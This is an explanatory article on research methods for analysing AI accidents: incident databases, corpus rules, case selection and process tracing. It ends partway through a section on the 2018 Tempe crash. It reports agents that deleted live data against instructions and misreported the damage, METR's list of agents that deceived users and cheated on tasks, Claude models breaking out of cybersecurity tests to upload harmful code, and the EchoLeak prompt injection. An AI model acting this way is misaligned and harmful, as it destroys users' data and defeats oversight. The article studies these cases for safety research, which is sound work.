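# Case studies and qualitative coding in AI accident analysis

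## Accident records and the questions put to them

Case studies and qualitative coding are two methods of learning from accidents by reading the records closely. In a case study, a researcher reconstructs one event in detail and tries to explain it. In qualitative coding, a researcher reads accounts of many events, sorts the events into categories by written rules, and usually counts how many fall into each category. Investigators of plane crashes and medical errors have used both methods for decades. Researchers now apply them to accidents involving artificial intelligence (AI), working mostly from news stories, court filings and users' accounts gathered in public databases.

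Accident records are harder to use for claims about AI systems in general. Suppose a researcher collects public records of 30 accidents in which coding agents (AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer) deleted or altered data without permission. In 24 of them, the agent could run destructive commands without a person approving each one. Approval steps may prevent data loss, but the researcher can't conclude this without also looking at sessions in which nothing went wrong. If four in five of all coding sessions run without approval, about 24 of the 30 accidents would be expected to come from such sessions even if approval made no difference.

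### Four questions

At least four questions are in play here, and they need different evidence.

1. Can this happen, and how did it happen? A single well-documented accident proves that it can, while explaining how takes detailed traces of that event, such as command logs, permissions and the user's instructions.
2. What kinds of accident are on record? This takes a clearly bounded set of records and a consistent way of sorting them.
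3. Does a given condition make accidents more likely? This takes a comparison between accidents and uneventful use, with the condition known for both.
4. How often do accidents happen? This takes a nearly complete count of accidents, or a good estimate of how many are missing, together with a measure of how much the systems were in use.

The hypothetical corpus can help a lot in answering the first two questions, but it lacks half the data needed for the other two, and careful reading cannot make up for that.

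Counts of reported incidents are easy to mistake for rates of failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. It puts 261 under "boundary violation", where the agent did more than the user had asked, and 88 under "unclear agent role", where people did not know that they were dealing with an AI or in what capacity it was acting. These counts describe the reported record, and Wang and colleagues draw no inference from the differences in size. They rule out the conclusion that agents overstep about three times as often as they mislead people about what they are.

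OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* presents media reports as a guide to how often AI harms occur, as well as to their types. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.) But the paper tracks the share of coverage going to each of 14 themes, and a theme's share can grow simply because journalists have become interested in it.

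### The basic terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system played a part in actual or narrowly avoided harm. A near miss is an event that could readily have caused harm but did not. An accident is an incident whose harm nobody intended, as opposed to deliberate misuse. Databases generally include both accidents and misuse. The AI Incident Database's page *LLM-integrated code assistants* lists agents that wiped their own users' data alongside a ransomware operator who used a coding agent to help break into companies. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents.) A study of accidents would include the data-wiping cases and exclude the ransomware case.

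A case is one accident as the study defines and counts it, and the corpus is the full set of cases. A study needs explicit rules for what makes one case, because the same accident can appear in several reports and databases. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software by instructing an AI, deleted the live database of SaaStr, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's company, although Lemkin had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The AI Incident Database records this event as *Incident 1152* and attaches five news reports, so a researcher who counted reports would count the accident five times. The OECD has its own entry for the event, so a researcher who pooled the two collections without checking for duplicates would count it twice.

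Coding here means assigning each case to categories by written rules, not programming. In the Replit record, codes from a taxonomy developed at MIT give the main cause as "AI", the timing as "post-deployment" and the intent as "unintentional". A machine assigned these codes, according to the record.

Exposure is the amount of use in which an accident could have happened, such as sessions for a coding agent or miles for a self-driving car. It is the denominator of any failure rate, and a list of accidents does not contain it.

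All of this depends on uncertain records. The two entries on the Replit deletion differ even on the harm. The machine-written rationale in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the data loss as permanent. In the AI Incident Database's version, the agent wrongly claimed that the deletion could not be reversed, which delayed recovery. Fortune (2025) quoted Lemkin as saying that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion and found it wrong. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable about the cause, the extent of the harm or the technical details of the system.

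### Harm that almost happened

The main definitions of an incident differ in how they treat near misses. The AI Incident Database (AIID) counts them as incidents, under the name "near harm". Its editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), set a fairly strict test in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. The system must have helped to start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system must have broken the chain. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power meets this test, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked.

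The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves the word "incident" for events that cause actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". Near misses count as hazards, but anyone looking for them in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has to pick them out from warnings and predictions under the same label. The hazards listed for 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a collapse in asset prices and a plan to launch a data center into orbit.

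The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, defines only a "serious incident". The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared definitions and found that the Act's, like the OECD's definition of an incident, excludes near misses. This matters because the Act's definition determines which events must be reported, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no harm has followed.

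Suppose a coding agent issues a command that would erase a company's live database. The three definitions apply roughly like this:

| What happens next | AIID | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command runs and the data is gone | Incident | Incident | Serious incident only if the damage is grave enough, for instance serious harm to property |
| An engineer notices and cuts the connection in time | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Not a serious incident |
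| The agent's built-in permission check blocks the command | Usually not an incident | Hazard at most | Not a serious incident |

The bottom row matters most to anyone studying safeguards, because the AIID's rules normally exclude events in which a permission check worked as designed. A corpus drawn from the AIID will therefore contain many safeguards that failed or were absent and very few that worked.

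### The public collections

Three collections supply most of the raw material. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is modeled on transport, where regulators have long kept accident records, according to its *About* page. Members of the public submit reports, and editors check them, decide whether each describes a new event, and write a short neutral summary. Wang and colleagues found 1,505 incidents in it on 17 June 2026. By late November the numbering had reached at least 1836, according to the database's page *Large language model developers*, but the highest number overstates the count of records because editors retire duplicates.

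Editors also search for incidents, and where they search affects the data. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database gained 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and worked backward through the local press to find what the international news had missed. A researcher who charted incidents by country without knowing that the cluster reflects his decision to look there would see a wave of AI harm in Kosovo.

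The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository is larger, with 2,249 entries on the same day in June. It also accepts submissions from the public. Its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, includes events that only potentially cause harm, if they become public. The repository covers controversies as well.

The OECD's monitor, by contrast, starts with a commercial service that scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. Language models then label the AI-related events as incidents, hazards or neither. They also label the individual articles, and if the two disagree, the event takes the label given to the majority of its articles. Another model writes the summary and checks whether the event is already in the collection. According to the OECD, articles that appear more than four days after the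 event are likely to become a separate entry. In early December 2026 the monitor held about 19,533 incidents and hazards.

That is more than ten times the AIID's figure in June, but the two figures measure different things. The OECD's total includes the forecasts and warnings, and its automatic grouping makes errors that an editor would probably catch. One entry for 1 December 2026 combines a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in Britain with a real attack on government systems in Canada. The Canadian attack also appears to have a separate entry. The monitor classed the combined entry as an incident partly because of the British test, whereas the AIID's guide normally excludes failures that stayed inside testing.

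None of the collections contains the others. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AIID, and found only six in both. Of the 30 distinct incidents, AIAAIC lacked 10 and the AIID lacked 14. All three collections depend on someone having made the event public, so their totals count only reported accidents.

### Why the samples are small

A corpus of 30 can be reasonable even with thousands of records available, because far fewer remain once the researcher wants accidents of one kind. Of the 148 incident numbers that the AIID added between May and July 2026, Atherton placed 11 in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those concern attackers. Scams and impersonation made up 27.

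Close reading also takes time, but accidents like these are hard to analyze without it. Several real events would fit the description of the hypothetical corpus, but their details differ considerably. In April 2026 an agent running in the programming tool Cursor took nine seconds to erase the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes rental-management software. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes this to a misreading of a routine task. In July an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted most of the files in the investor Matt Shumer's home directory because it got a folder name wrong. Three days later, according to the engineer Bruno Lemos, the same model emptied a table of users in his live database. It was cleaning up after a test, and the project's settings for the test database pointed to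 the real one. "Agent deletes data" describes all three events, but the remedy for a wrong folder name would not have helped Lemos, whose agent was using a setting that was already wrong.

Organizations had to learn from a handful of events long before AI. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two broad strategies they use. One is to get more out of each event by recording more details and interpreting it from more than one point of view. The other is to also learn from near misses and imagined scenarios, which explains the "or fewer" in the title. For example, an airline that has had no collisions can still study the occasions when two planes came too close.

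Neither strategy guarantees knowledge, as March and colleagues acknowledge. An organization needs its members to agree on what an event meant, and it also needs that shared reading to be correct. A team may all accept a false story about a deleted database. Similarly, two researchers who read the 30 hypothetical accidents could agree on every category and still be wrong.

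## Defining a case and assembling the corpus

To build a corpus, a researcher fixes the unit of counting, writes rules for what to include, searches, decides when to stop, merges duplicates, grades the evidence and freezes the list. Three collections from 2026 handled these steps very differently. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalog 487 public disclosures about AI agents. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audits 22 incidents in which an agent went beyond what its operator had approved. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a running list, with 44 entries so far, of agents that deliberately acted against their users' intentions. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.)

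### What one case stands for

The AIID attaches every report of an event to one incident, as it did with the five news stories on the Replit deletion. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat later developments the same way. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates afterward, the regulator's notice becomes another report on the same incident.

Events that keep repeating are harder to count. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, imagine receiving a report of every mistake a face-recognition system makes at a checkpoint. Writing up each mistake in full would overwhelm the editors, but a single record would hide how many there were. Their solution is the "variant", a separate event with the same system, the same causes and similar harms. Each variant gets a number under the original incident. The current guide keeps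 roughly this test, but editors may open a new incident if filing the event as a variant would obscure who was involved or why it mattered. The total number of incidents therefore depends partly on their judgment.

The guide also allows one entry for a campaign and another for a single event within it. This makes the event easier to find, but a researcher who counts both entries counts the event twice.

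Records also vary widely in scope. On the AI Incident Database's *Agentic AI system* page, one incident is an unauthorized purchase of $31.43 by OpenAI's Operator agent, and another covers several criminal schemes, including the extortion of at least 17 organizations. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident, to count how many institutions or systems failed, or as one incident per family, to show how far the harm spread.

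Kumar and colleagues count registry records. A malware campaign gets one record no matter how many people downloaded the malware. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading equal numbers of records as equal numbers of people affected. Bouke's units also vary. One of the 22 incidents is the deletion of a production database, another involved about 1,200 agents on an improvised message channel, and a third combines several cases from METR.

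The choice of unit can change a finding. Suppose one of the 30 hypothetical accidents was a faulty update to a coding agent, which deleted the files of 12 users. If the update counts as one case, the total stays at 30, and in 24 of those (80%) the agent could run destructive commands without approval. If each affected user counts as a case, the total rises to 41. The share then rises to 35 of 41 (85%) if the faulty agent needed no approval. If it did need approval, and users gave it without seeing the danger, the share falls by about 20 percentage points, to 24 of 41 (59%).

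A workable definition of a case for this corpus is all the data loss that follows from one task given to one agent. Under this definition, an agent erasing a database and its backups in one go, as happened at PocketOS, counts as one case, and the faulty update counts as 12. The researcher should mark those 12 as related so that readers can also calculate the share counting the group as one case.

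### Rules for what gets in

The AIID has five requirements for an incident: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a company collects data for an AI program and exposes it through ordinary mistakes in access control, the event does not qualify, because the AI did not cause the leak.

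An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system broke the chain leading to harm, and whether it meets this requirement often depends on small details. If a bank employee stops a voice-cloning scam victim who is about to transfer money, the event counts, provided that a source documents both the scam and the intervention. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't count if nobody relies on it. A failed attack on an AI system counts only if it put a real target in credible danger, so editors don't record every blocked probe.

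The three 2026 collections would treat the data deletions described earlier quite differently:

- The registry of Kumar and colleagues covers security research as well as accidents. Of its 487 records, 285 are disclosed vulnerabilities or research demonstrations, and only 92 are failures that no attacker triggered. A researcher studying accidents would start from those 92.
- Bouke requires a primary source, meaning a report by the developer, the evaluator, a government body or a regulator. Press coverage can supply only dates and context. This favors events that laboratories investigate themselves, and only one of the 22 incidents happened in ordinary deployment. That one is a database deletion from July 2025. Nothing on the list matches the PocketOS deletion or the one that Bruno Lemos described, perhaps because both became known through the people affected.
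- METR requires the agent to have acted deliberately against the user's intention. An agent that deletes a home directory because it got a folder name wrong would probably not qualify, however much it destroyed.

Rules about detail also affect what a corpus contains. METR took from public documents every individual incident described "in sufficient detail", which is reasonable for a list meant for close reading. But many accounts omit what a study of safeguards needs. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources lack information on how the safeguards performed. If the hypothetical study admitted only accidents with a known approval setting, it would exclude many cases. It might also favor accidents that got attention because an approval step was missing.

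Researchers should write these rules before they read the cases, because someone who already knows the stories can adjust the rules to suit a favored explanation, even without meaning to. The hypothetical corpus consists of 30 deletions "without permission", and in six of them a person had to approve destructive commands. Suppose that in four of those six, the user clicked "approve" without understanding the command. A researcher who believes approval steps work might decide, after reading the cases, that those clicks counted as permission and drop all four. The share of cases without an approval step would then rise from 24 of 30 (80%) to 24 of 26 (92%). Either reading of "permission" is defensible, but the researcher should choose one before knowing how it would change the result.

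Some revision is normal because nobody can foresee every difficult case. It is sensible to try the rules on a few accidents that will not enter the corpus and fix what proves unclear before starting. If a rule has to change later, the researcher should log the change and apply the new rule to every candidate, including those already rejected. Atherton and McGregor let editors depart from the AIID's rules where following them would make a record less accurate, but ask for a brief note when the departure affects what counts as the incident. Their guide changed on 1 October 2026, and the new version does not require editors to rework old records all at once. A corpus taken from the AIID can therefore contain records made under different rules.

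### Searching and stopping

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations, court records and the press. According to the registry's website (Enkrypt AI, *Agent Incident Registry*, 2026), they gathered leads by source and never by type of attack. This is a good precaution, because a team that set out to find, say, 50 cases of each kind of attack would have decided the proportions in advance.

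Search terms can cause the same problem. Bouke combined words for agents with phrases such as "loss of control", "sandbox escape" and "impossible or infeasible task". Six of the 22 incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its limits. The search terms may have had little effect on that share, since Bouke also looked for safety tests and followed citations and developers' publications. But such a share is more convincing when the query did not include the suspected cause. In the hypothetical study, a search for "agent deleted database without approval" would raise the figure of 24 in 30 before any coding began.

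METR used an AI agent to search public documents and found 24 incidents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (documents in which a developer reports on its tests of a new model) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies that publish detailed accounts supply more cases, so these counts don't show how often each company's agents misbehave. METR also received two incidents from companies on condition of anonymity.

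Bouke stopped searching when two query rounds in a row found nothing new that met the inclusion criteria. A stopping rule like this keeps a researcher from quitting as soon as the results look right. But, as Bouke acknowledges, the outcome depends on the order of the queries. For example, someone might search for "agent deleted database", then "agent wiped database" and "agent erased database". If the last two searches find only what the first found, the rule ends the search before anyone tries "agent overwrote files". A partial remedy is to write the full list of queries first, run all of them, and apply the stopping rule only to queries added later.

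The registry instead has a cutoff date, 5 September 2026. The date shows which period the records cover, but not whether the searches had stopped turning up new cases. The registry's searches were in English, so Kumar and colleagues relied on the AIID's English summaries for some events in non-English-speaking countries. METR is still adding incidents as it finds them.

### Merging duplicates

The 17 kinds of source produced 602 candidates for the registry. Kumar and colleagues looked for pairs with the same identifier, source or quotation, a matching company and date, or a similar title. A curator checked every proposed match, and the team merged 115 duplicates (almost one candidate in five), which left the 487 records.

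Researchers may count a famous accident twice if they fail to match its reports, or they may merge two accidents into one, as the OECD's monitor did with a test in Britain and an attack in Canada. Deletions by coding agents are easy to confuse because the accounts are so similar. An anonymous forum post and a later news story about a named company may describe the same event. To check, researchers can compare the product, the date, the wording of the agent's apology and the amount of data lost. If these details don't settle the question, researchers should keep both accounts and flag the pair.

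*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) introduces a method for automatically linking new reports to existing AIID incidents. This could save editors a lot of searching, but two accounts can be similar in meaning and still concern different events, so a person should make the final decision.

Ready-made collections also overlap. Bouke's bundled entry draws on the METR report for which METR first assembled its list, so adding the 22 to the 44 would count some events twice. It is also hard to tell from the duplicates how many accidents are missing. Overlap between two lists can sometimes be used to estimate the total, but only if the lists were compiled more or less independently. The registry's sources draw on one another, and Kumar and colleagues decline to make such an estimate.

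### Grading the evidence

To enter the registry, a record needed at least one source that the team had retrieved and a word-for-word quotation supporting the event. Kumar and colleagues rated 457 records as high confidence and the other 30 as medium because they relied on secondary reports. The team quarantined another 52 leads that had no retrievable source and left them out of all statistics. These 52 are not part of the reduction from 602 to 487. Quarantining leads is better than deleting them, since a source may turn up later and readers can see how many leads fell short.

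Bouke graded each answer about an incident by its source. An answer is "High" if Bouke read the primary report, "Medium" if part of the report was inaccessible or came through another source that quoted it, and "Low" if there was only press or blog coverage. Bouke read a primary source in full for 18 of the 22 incidents, and a secondary source that quoted it for the other four.

These grades describe where a claim came from and how directly the researcher could read it, not whether it is true. Kumar and colleagues point out that a quotation proves that a source made a claim but does not confirm every detail. A developer's account of its own accident can earn the top grade in both systems, even though the developer may have reasons to play down its responsibility. Atherton and McGregor therefore recommend combining official documents with independent reporting where possible.

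Grading the evidence for each fact separately works better than giving the whole case one grade. In the Replit accident, good sources agree that the agent deleted the database, but the records conflict on whether the loss was permanent, and a single grade would hide that difference. In the hypothetical corpus, a log might prove the deletion while the only evidence for the approval setting is the user's memory. The grade for the approval setting matters most because the study's main comparison uses that setting. The researcher can then repeat the count with only the well-documented settings and report both results.

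METR uses an AI model to score how far each agent overreached and how much it tried to deceive. The scores do not rate the quality of the evidence, though METR warns that many public accounts contain very little information, which makes grading harder.

### Freezing and publishing the list

Live databases change, so a study needs a fixed copy. AIID editors add incidents, retire duplicates and merge the entries for companies and products, so a company's incident count can change without any new accident. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date of the export they used. METR's count of 44 needs a date for the same reason.

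A published corpus should let outsiders retrace how it was assembled. Kumar and colleagues prepared a fixed copy of theirs that includes the codes, the analysis and a record of which candidates they merged into each entry. Each entry has a permanent number that they will never reuse. Outside checks are especially valuable because their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. According to the registry's website in September 2026, readers still had to contact Enkrypt AI before reusing the data, and an open license would come with the paper.

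Bouke published the coded incidents with a source and grade for each answer, and kept a log of every exclusion and the reason for it. Researchers often neglect the exclusion log. Someone who doubts the 80% in the hypothetical study would want to see the rejected accidents first, because four wrongly rejected cases could change that figure a lot.

### Choosing cases for a purpose

A researcher can select exhaustively, by taking every event that meets the rules, or purposively, by picking cases that are likely to be informative. The registry is meant to be exhaustive within its 17 kinds of source. Bouke also included everything the search found that met the rules, but calls the audit purposive and treats its counts as applying only to that corpus. Part of METR's list is purposive. In its own tests, METR had found more than 100 solutions in which an agent cheated, and it chose the 18 it considered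 most interesting after a quick, ad hoc review.

Incidents chosen for interest can illustrate the range of agent behavior, but they can't be used to estimate how common each behavior is. Suppose that 20 of 100 cheating solutions involve deception, and that a reviewer who finds deception interesting picks 14 of those and four others. Deception then appears in 78% of the selection but only 20% of the original group. Selection may similarly have affected the proportion of METR's incidents in which the agent both overreached and deceived, which was 25 of 44. Those 25 incidents still prove that agents sometimes do both, and their details can help engineers design better monitoring.

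When reviewers choose cases for their interest, the absence of a certain kind of case can be more informative. METR reports that none of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence in logs. A reviewer looking for striking cases would probably have picked such an event if one had occurred, so its absence is some evidence that it didn't happen in the 100 or so solutions METR reviewed. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, since METR cannot rule out worse incidents that companies missed or withheld.

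Exhaustive lists support a wider range of claims, including claims about proportions within the record, but they are often most useful for finding gaps. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. Every test involves an attacker who plants instructions for the agent to find, whereas 92 failures in the registry involved no attacker. The tests therefore miss this kind of failure, and 20 examples would have shown that almost as well as 92.

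Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, set out seven ways to choose cases for close study. Applied to data deletions, with approval steps as the suspected cause, they look roughly like this:

| Type | What the researcher picks | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | A case that fits the general pattern | An agent with no approval step deletes a database |
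| Diverse | Cases that cover the full range | One deletion from a wrong folder name, one from a wrong setting and one from a misread task |
| Extreme | A case with an unusually high or low value | The largest loss of data on record |
| Deviant | A case that breaks the pattern | A person approves every command, and the data is lost anyway |
| Influential | A case that strongly affects the overall result | The faulty update that hit 12 users |
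| Most similar | Cases alike in almost everything except the suspected cause or the outcome | Two near-identical sessions, only one of which had an approval step |
| Most different | Cases that share the suspected cause and the outcome but little else | Deletions at a bank and on a student's laptop, both without approval |

Diverse cases help build categories because they cover the range, but Seawright and Gerring note that they may not reflect how common each kind is in the population. If the researcher picks one deletion of each kind, all kinds will appear equally common.

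Random selection works badly for very small samples, although it would avoid favoritism. Seawright and Gerring simulated this with a quantity that ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. They drew 500 random samples of 1,000 cases and 500 of five cases. The large samples' averages were typically off by about 0.009, and the small samples' by about 0.128. By the same arithmetic, the averages of samples of 30 would typically be off by about 0.05, which is tolerable for many purposes. However, in *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods*, Herron and Quinn (2016) simulated nine selection methods for estimating causal effects and found that random, influential and diverse selection generally did best.

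All of these methods select cases from a population, and Seawright and Gerring say that theirs cannot work if the researcher knows almost nothing about that population. No list of all AI accidents exists, so a "typical" deletion is typical only of the recorded ones. For the hypothetical study, a reasonable plan is to collect every recorded deletion that meets the rules, use the full set for counting, and then reconstruct a few cases in detail. Those few should include a deviant case, such as a deletion that happened even though a person approved every command. Researchers would probably learn more about approval steps from that case than from a 25th deletion with no approval step.

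## Reconstructing a single accident

To explain one accident, a researcher lists the possible explanations, works out what traces each would have left, and checks which traces exist. Political scientists call this process tracing. It suits cases like the deviant case in the hypothetical corpus, where the coding agent deleted the company's customer records even though a user had approved every command.

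The researcher starts with a timeline. Each entry has a time, an event and a source, and covers only what someone observed or a machine recorded, such as "At 14:02 the agent ran cleanup.sh (server log)." The researcher leaves out statements like "The agent got confused" because they are explanations. Gaps get their own entries, since an hour without logs may contain the decisive step.

Next come the rival explanations. This deletion has at least four:

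- Habit: the approval prompt showed that the command would delete the records, and the user clicked "approve" without reading it.
- Hidden danger: the user read the prompt, but it showed only the name of a script and not the deletion inside it.
- Bypass: the deletion never reached the approval step, because the agent ran it through a program that the user had approved earlier.
- Wrong suspect: a colleague or a scheduled job deleted the records, and the agent got the blame.

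If the user clicked out of habit, the click probably came fast. If the prompt hid the danger, a saved copy should show the script's name but not mention deletion. If the prompt was bypassed, the database log would show a deletion with no matching prompt, and if the researcher suspects the wrong party, it would show a deletion under another account. The researcher should write these predictions down before looking, because it is easy to fit almost any trace to a favored explanation afterward.

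### Four kinds of test

Some traces are much stronger evidence than others. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests, based on whether the explanation requires the trace and whether anything else could have produced it. Failing a "hoop" test rules an explanation out, but passing gives it little support. Passing a "smoking gun" test strongly supports an explanation, but failing does little to weaken it. A "doubly decisive" test strongly supports an explanation that passes and rules out one that fails, while a "straw in the wind" test does neither.

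Andrew Bennett, another political scientist, later restated the tests in terms of probability, using Bayes' rule:

odds after seeing the trace = odds before × (probability of the trace under one explanation ÷ its probability under the rival)

Suppose the researcher considers habit and hidden danger equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. No copy of the prompt survives, but the log shows that the user clicked "approve" within one second. The researcher would expect such a fast click with probability 0.8 if the user acted out of habit, and 0.1 if the user read the prompt first. Dividing 0.8 by 0.1 gives 8, so the odds become 8 to 1 in favor of habit. If the user had clicked after more than one second, the probabilities would be 0.2 and 0.9, and the odds of habit would be 2 to 9.

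The table applies the same arithmetic to an example of each test, always starting from even odds. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Test of the habit explanation | Trace | Probability if habit | Probability if hidden danger | Odds if found | Odds if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The user had approved 60 other commands that afternoon | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
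| Hoop | The user asked no question about the command before approving it | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| Smoking gun | Before anyone noticed the loss, the user told a colleague about clicking "yes" without reading | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 to 1 | 1 to 1.2 |
| Doubly decisive | A saved copy of the prompt shows the deletion in plain words | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 to 1 | 1 to 20 |

The last column applies only if the researcher looked somewhere that would have kept the trace. If the company erases its chats every night, for example, a missing message is not evidence that nobody sent it.

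The odds also compare only the explanations in the calculation. The user may have approved the script quickly because they recognized it from earlier, harmless runs. If a fast click is just as likely under this third explanation as under habit (0.8), and all three explanations start out equally likely, the probability of habit after the click is only 47%. Multiplying odds from several traces is safe only if the traces are independent. If two logs record the same click, the odds are still 8 to 1, not 64 to 1.

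The inputs are judgments, so it helps to try other values. With 0.6 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.1, the fast click gives odds of only 2 to 1. The numbers are useful mainly because they show a critic which judgment to dispute.

### What would have happened otherwise

To call something a cause, the researcher also has to ask whether the harm would have happened without it, which lawyers call the but-for test. The researcher has to specify what would have happened instead, because "without the user's inattention" could mean that the user reads the prompt and cancels, or that the user reads it and approves anyway, thinking that the command concerns a test database.

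Many factors usually pass the counterfactual test, which asks whether the accident would have been avoided without a given factor. The records would have survived if the user had canceled, if the agent had lacked the password to the live database, or if the company had kept a separate backup. The test does not rank these factors. It can also miss a cause. If a faulty scheduled job had been about to delete the same records that night, they would have been lost even without the agent, so the agent would fail the test despite having deleted them.

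Investigators normally have to answer but-for questions by argument, but with an AI agent they can sometimes rerun part of the event. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a package containing harmful code to PyPI, a public site that supplies most packages for the programming language Python. The model wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated.

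To test whether the model would have stopped if it had seen better evidence that its targets were real, Anthropic added such evidence to the transcript just before the model committed to the upload, then ran the model again from there. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Adding a line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it still looked for a simulated way to upload it.

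Anthropic also tried reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it took three turns between the reminder and that action. An investigator who asked only whether a reminder would have prevented the harm would miss the effect of its timing.

Anthropic describes limits to these experiments. Another Claude model had to make up the responses of the outside computers, and the edited transcripts still contained earlier misbehavior that the model may just have continued. Reruns also measure how often a behavior occurs, which doesn't settle how to interpret the original event. One internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized that its target was real, but it kept going in most reruns, so Anthropic concludes that its stopping the first time may have been luck.

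### The records an investigation needs

Reruns require the full transcript and the same model, which outsiders rarely have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigation of an agent needs and first distinguishes three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information in a particular use. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, chose a course of action or carried it out. The term does not imply a humanlike mind. In Bruno Lemos's case, the setting that pointed to the live database was a contextual factor, and the agent's failure to check it might count as a cognitive error.

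| Information | What it includes | What outsiders usually have |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, web pages and other material the agent received, reasoning traces, actions, records from the surrounding software, timestamps | Excerpts that a user or company chose to publish |
| System documentation and access | Exact model version, settings, change logs, training information, access to the model for reruns | A public description of the model, and sometimes the version |
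| Tool information | Permissions, how the agent got access, what the tool returned, its errors, its state before and after | Public manuals and the user's account of the permissions |

Reasoning traces (the text a model generates while it works) and recorded actions can help identify all three kinds of cause. Developers and the companies that deploy agents hold most of this information, though users may know best which accounts and permissions they gave the agent. The records may be kept only briefly. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing. A researcher who learns of an accident two months later may find that the log no longer exists.

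Sidhu and colleagues would add organizational records that show, for example, who could approve a change and what safeguards the company had documented. They also warn that current agents' memory systems may not preserve enough for investigators to trace what happened.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak to show what is missing from public accounts. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories showed that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model mistook the attacker's commands for the user's or recognized the difference and obeyed them anyway. Finding out requires the logs and reasoning traces, and it matters because the two problems probably need different fixes.

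### Tempe and PocketOS

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, had most of what it needed to reconstruct the accident. It can legally demand records and testimony, and it interviewed those involved and obtained data from the car and video from inside it. Fortune (2019) reported that the board released more than 400 pages of documents before it assigned a cause. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which covers only the automation, is 16 pages long.

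KQED, drawing on the preliminary report, and the NTSB's own summary give the last seconds in detail:

- About 6 seconds before impact, the driving system detected Herzberg.
- At 1.3 seconds, it determined that the car needed to brake hard.
- At about 1 second, the human operator looked back at the road.
- At 0.02 seconds, the operator began to steer left. The car was traveling at 39 mph.

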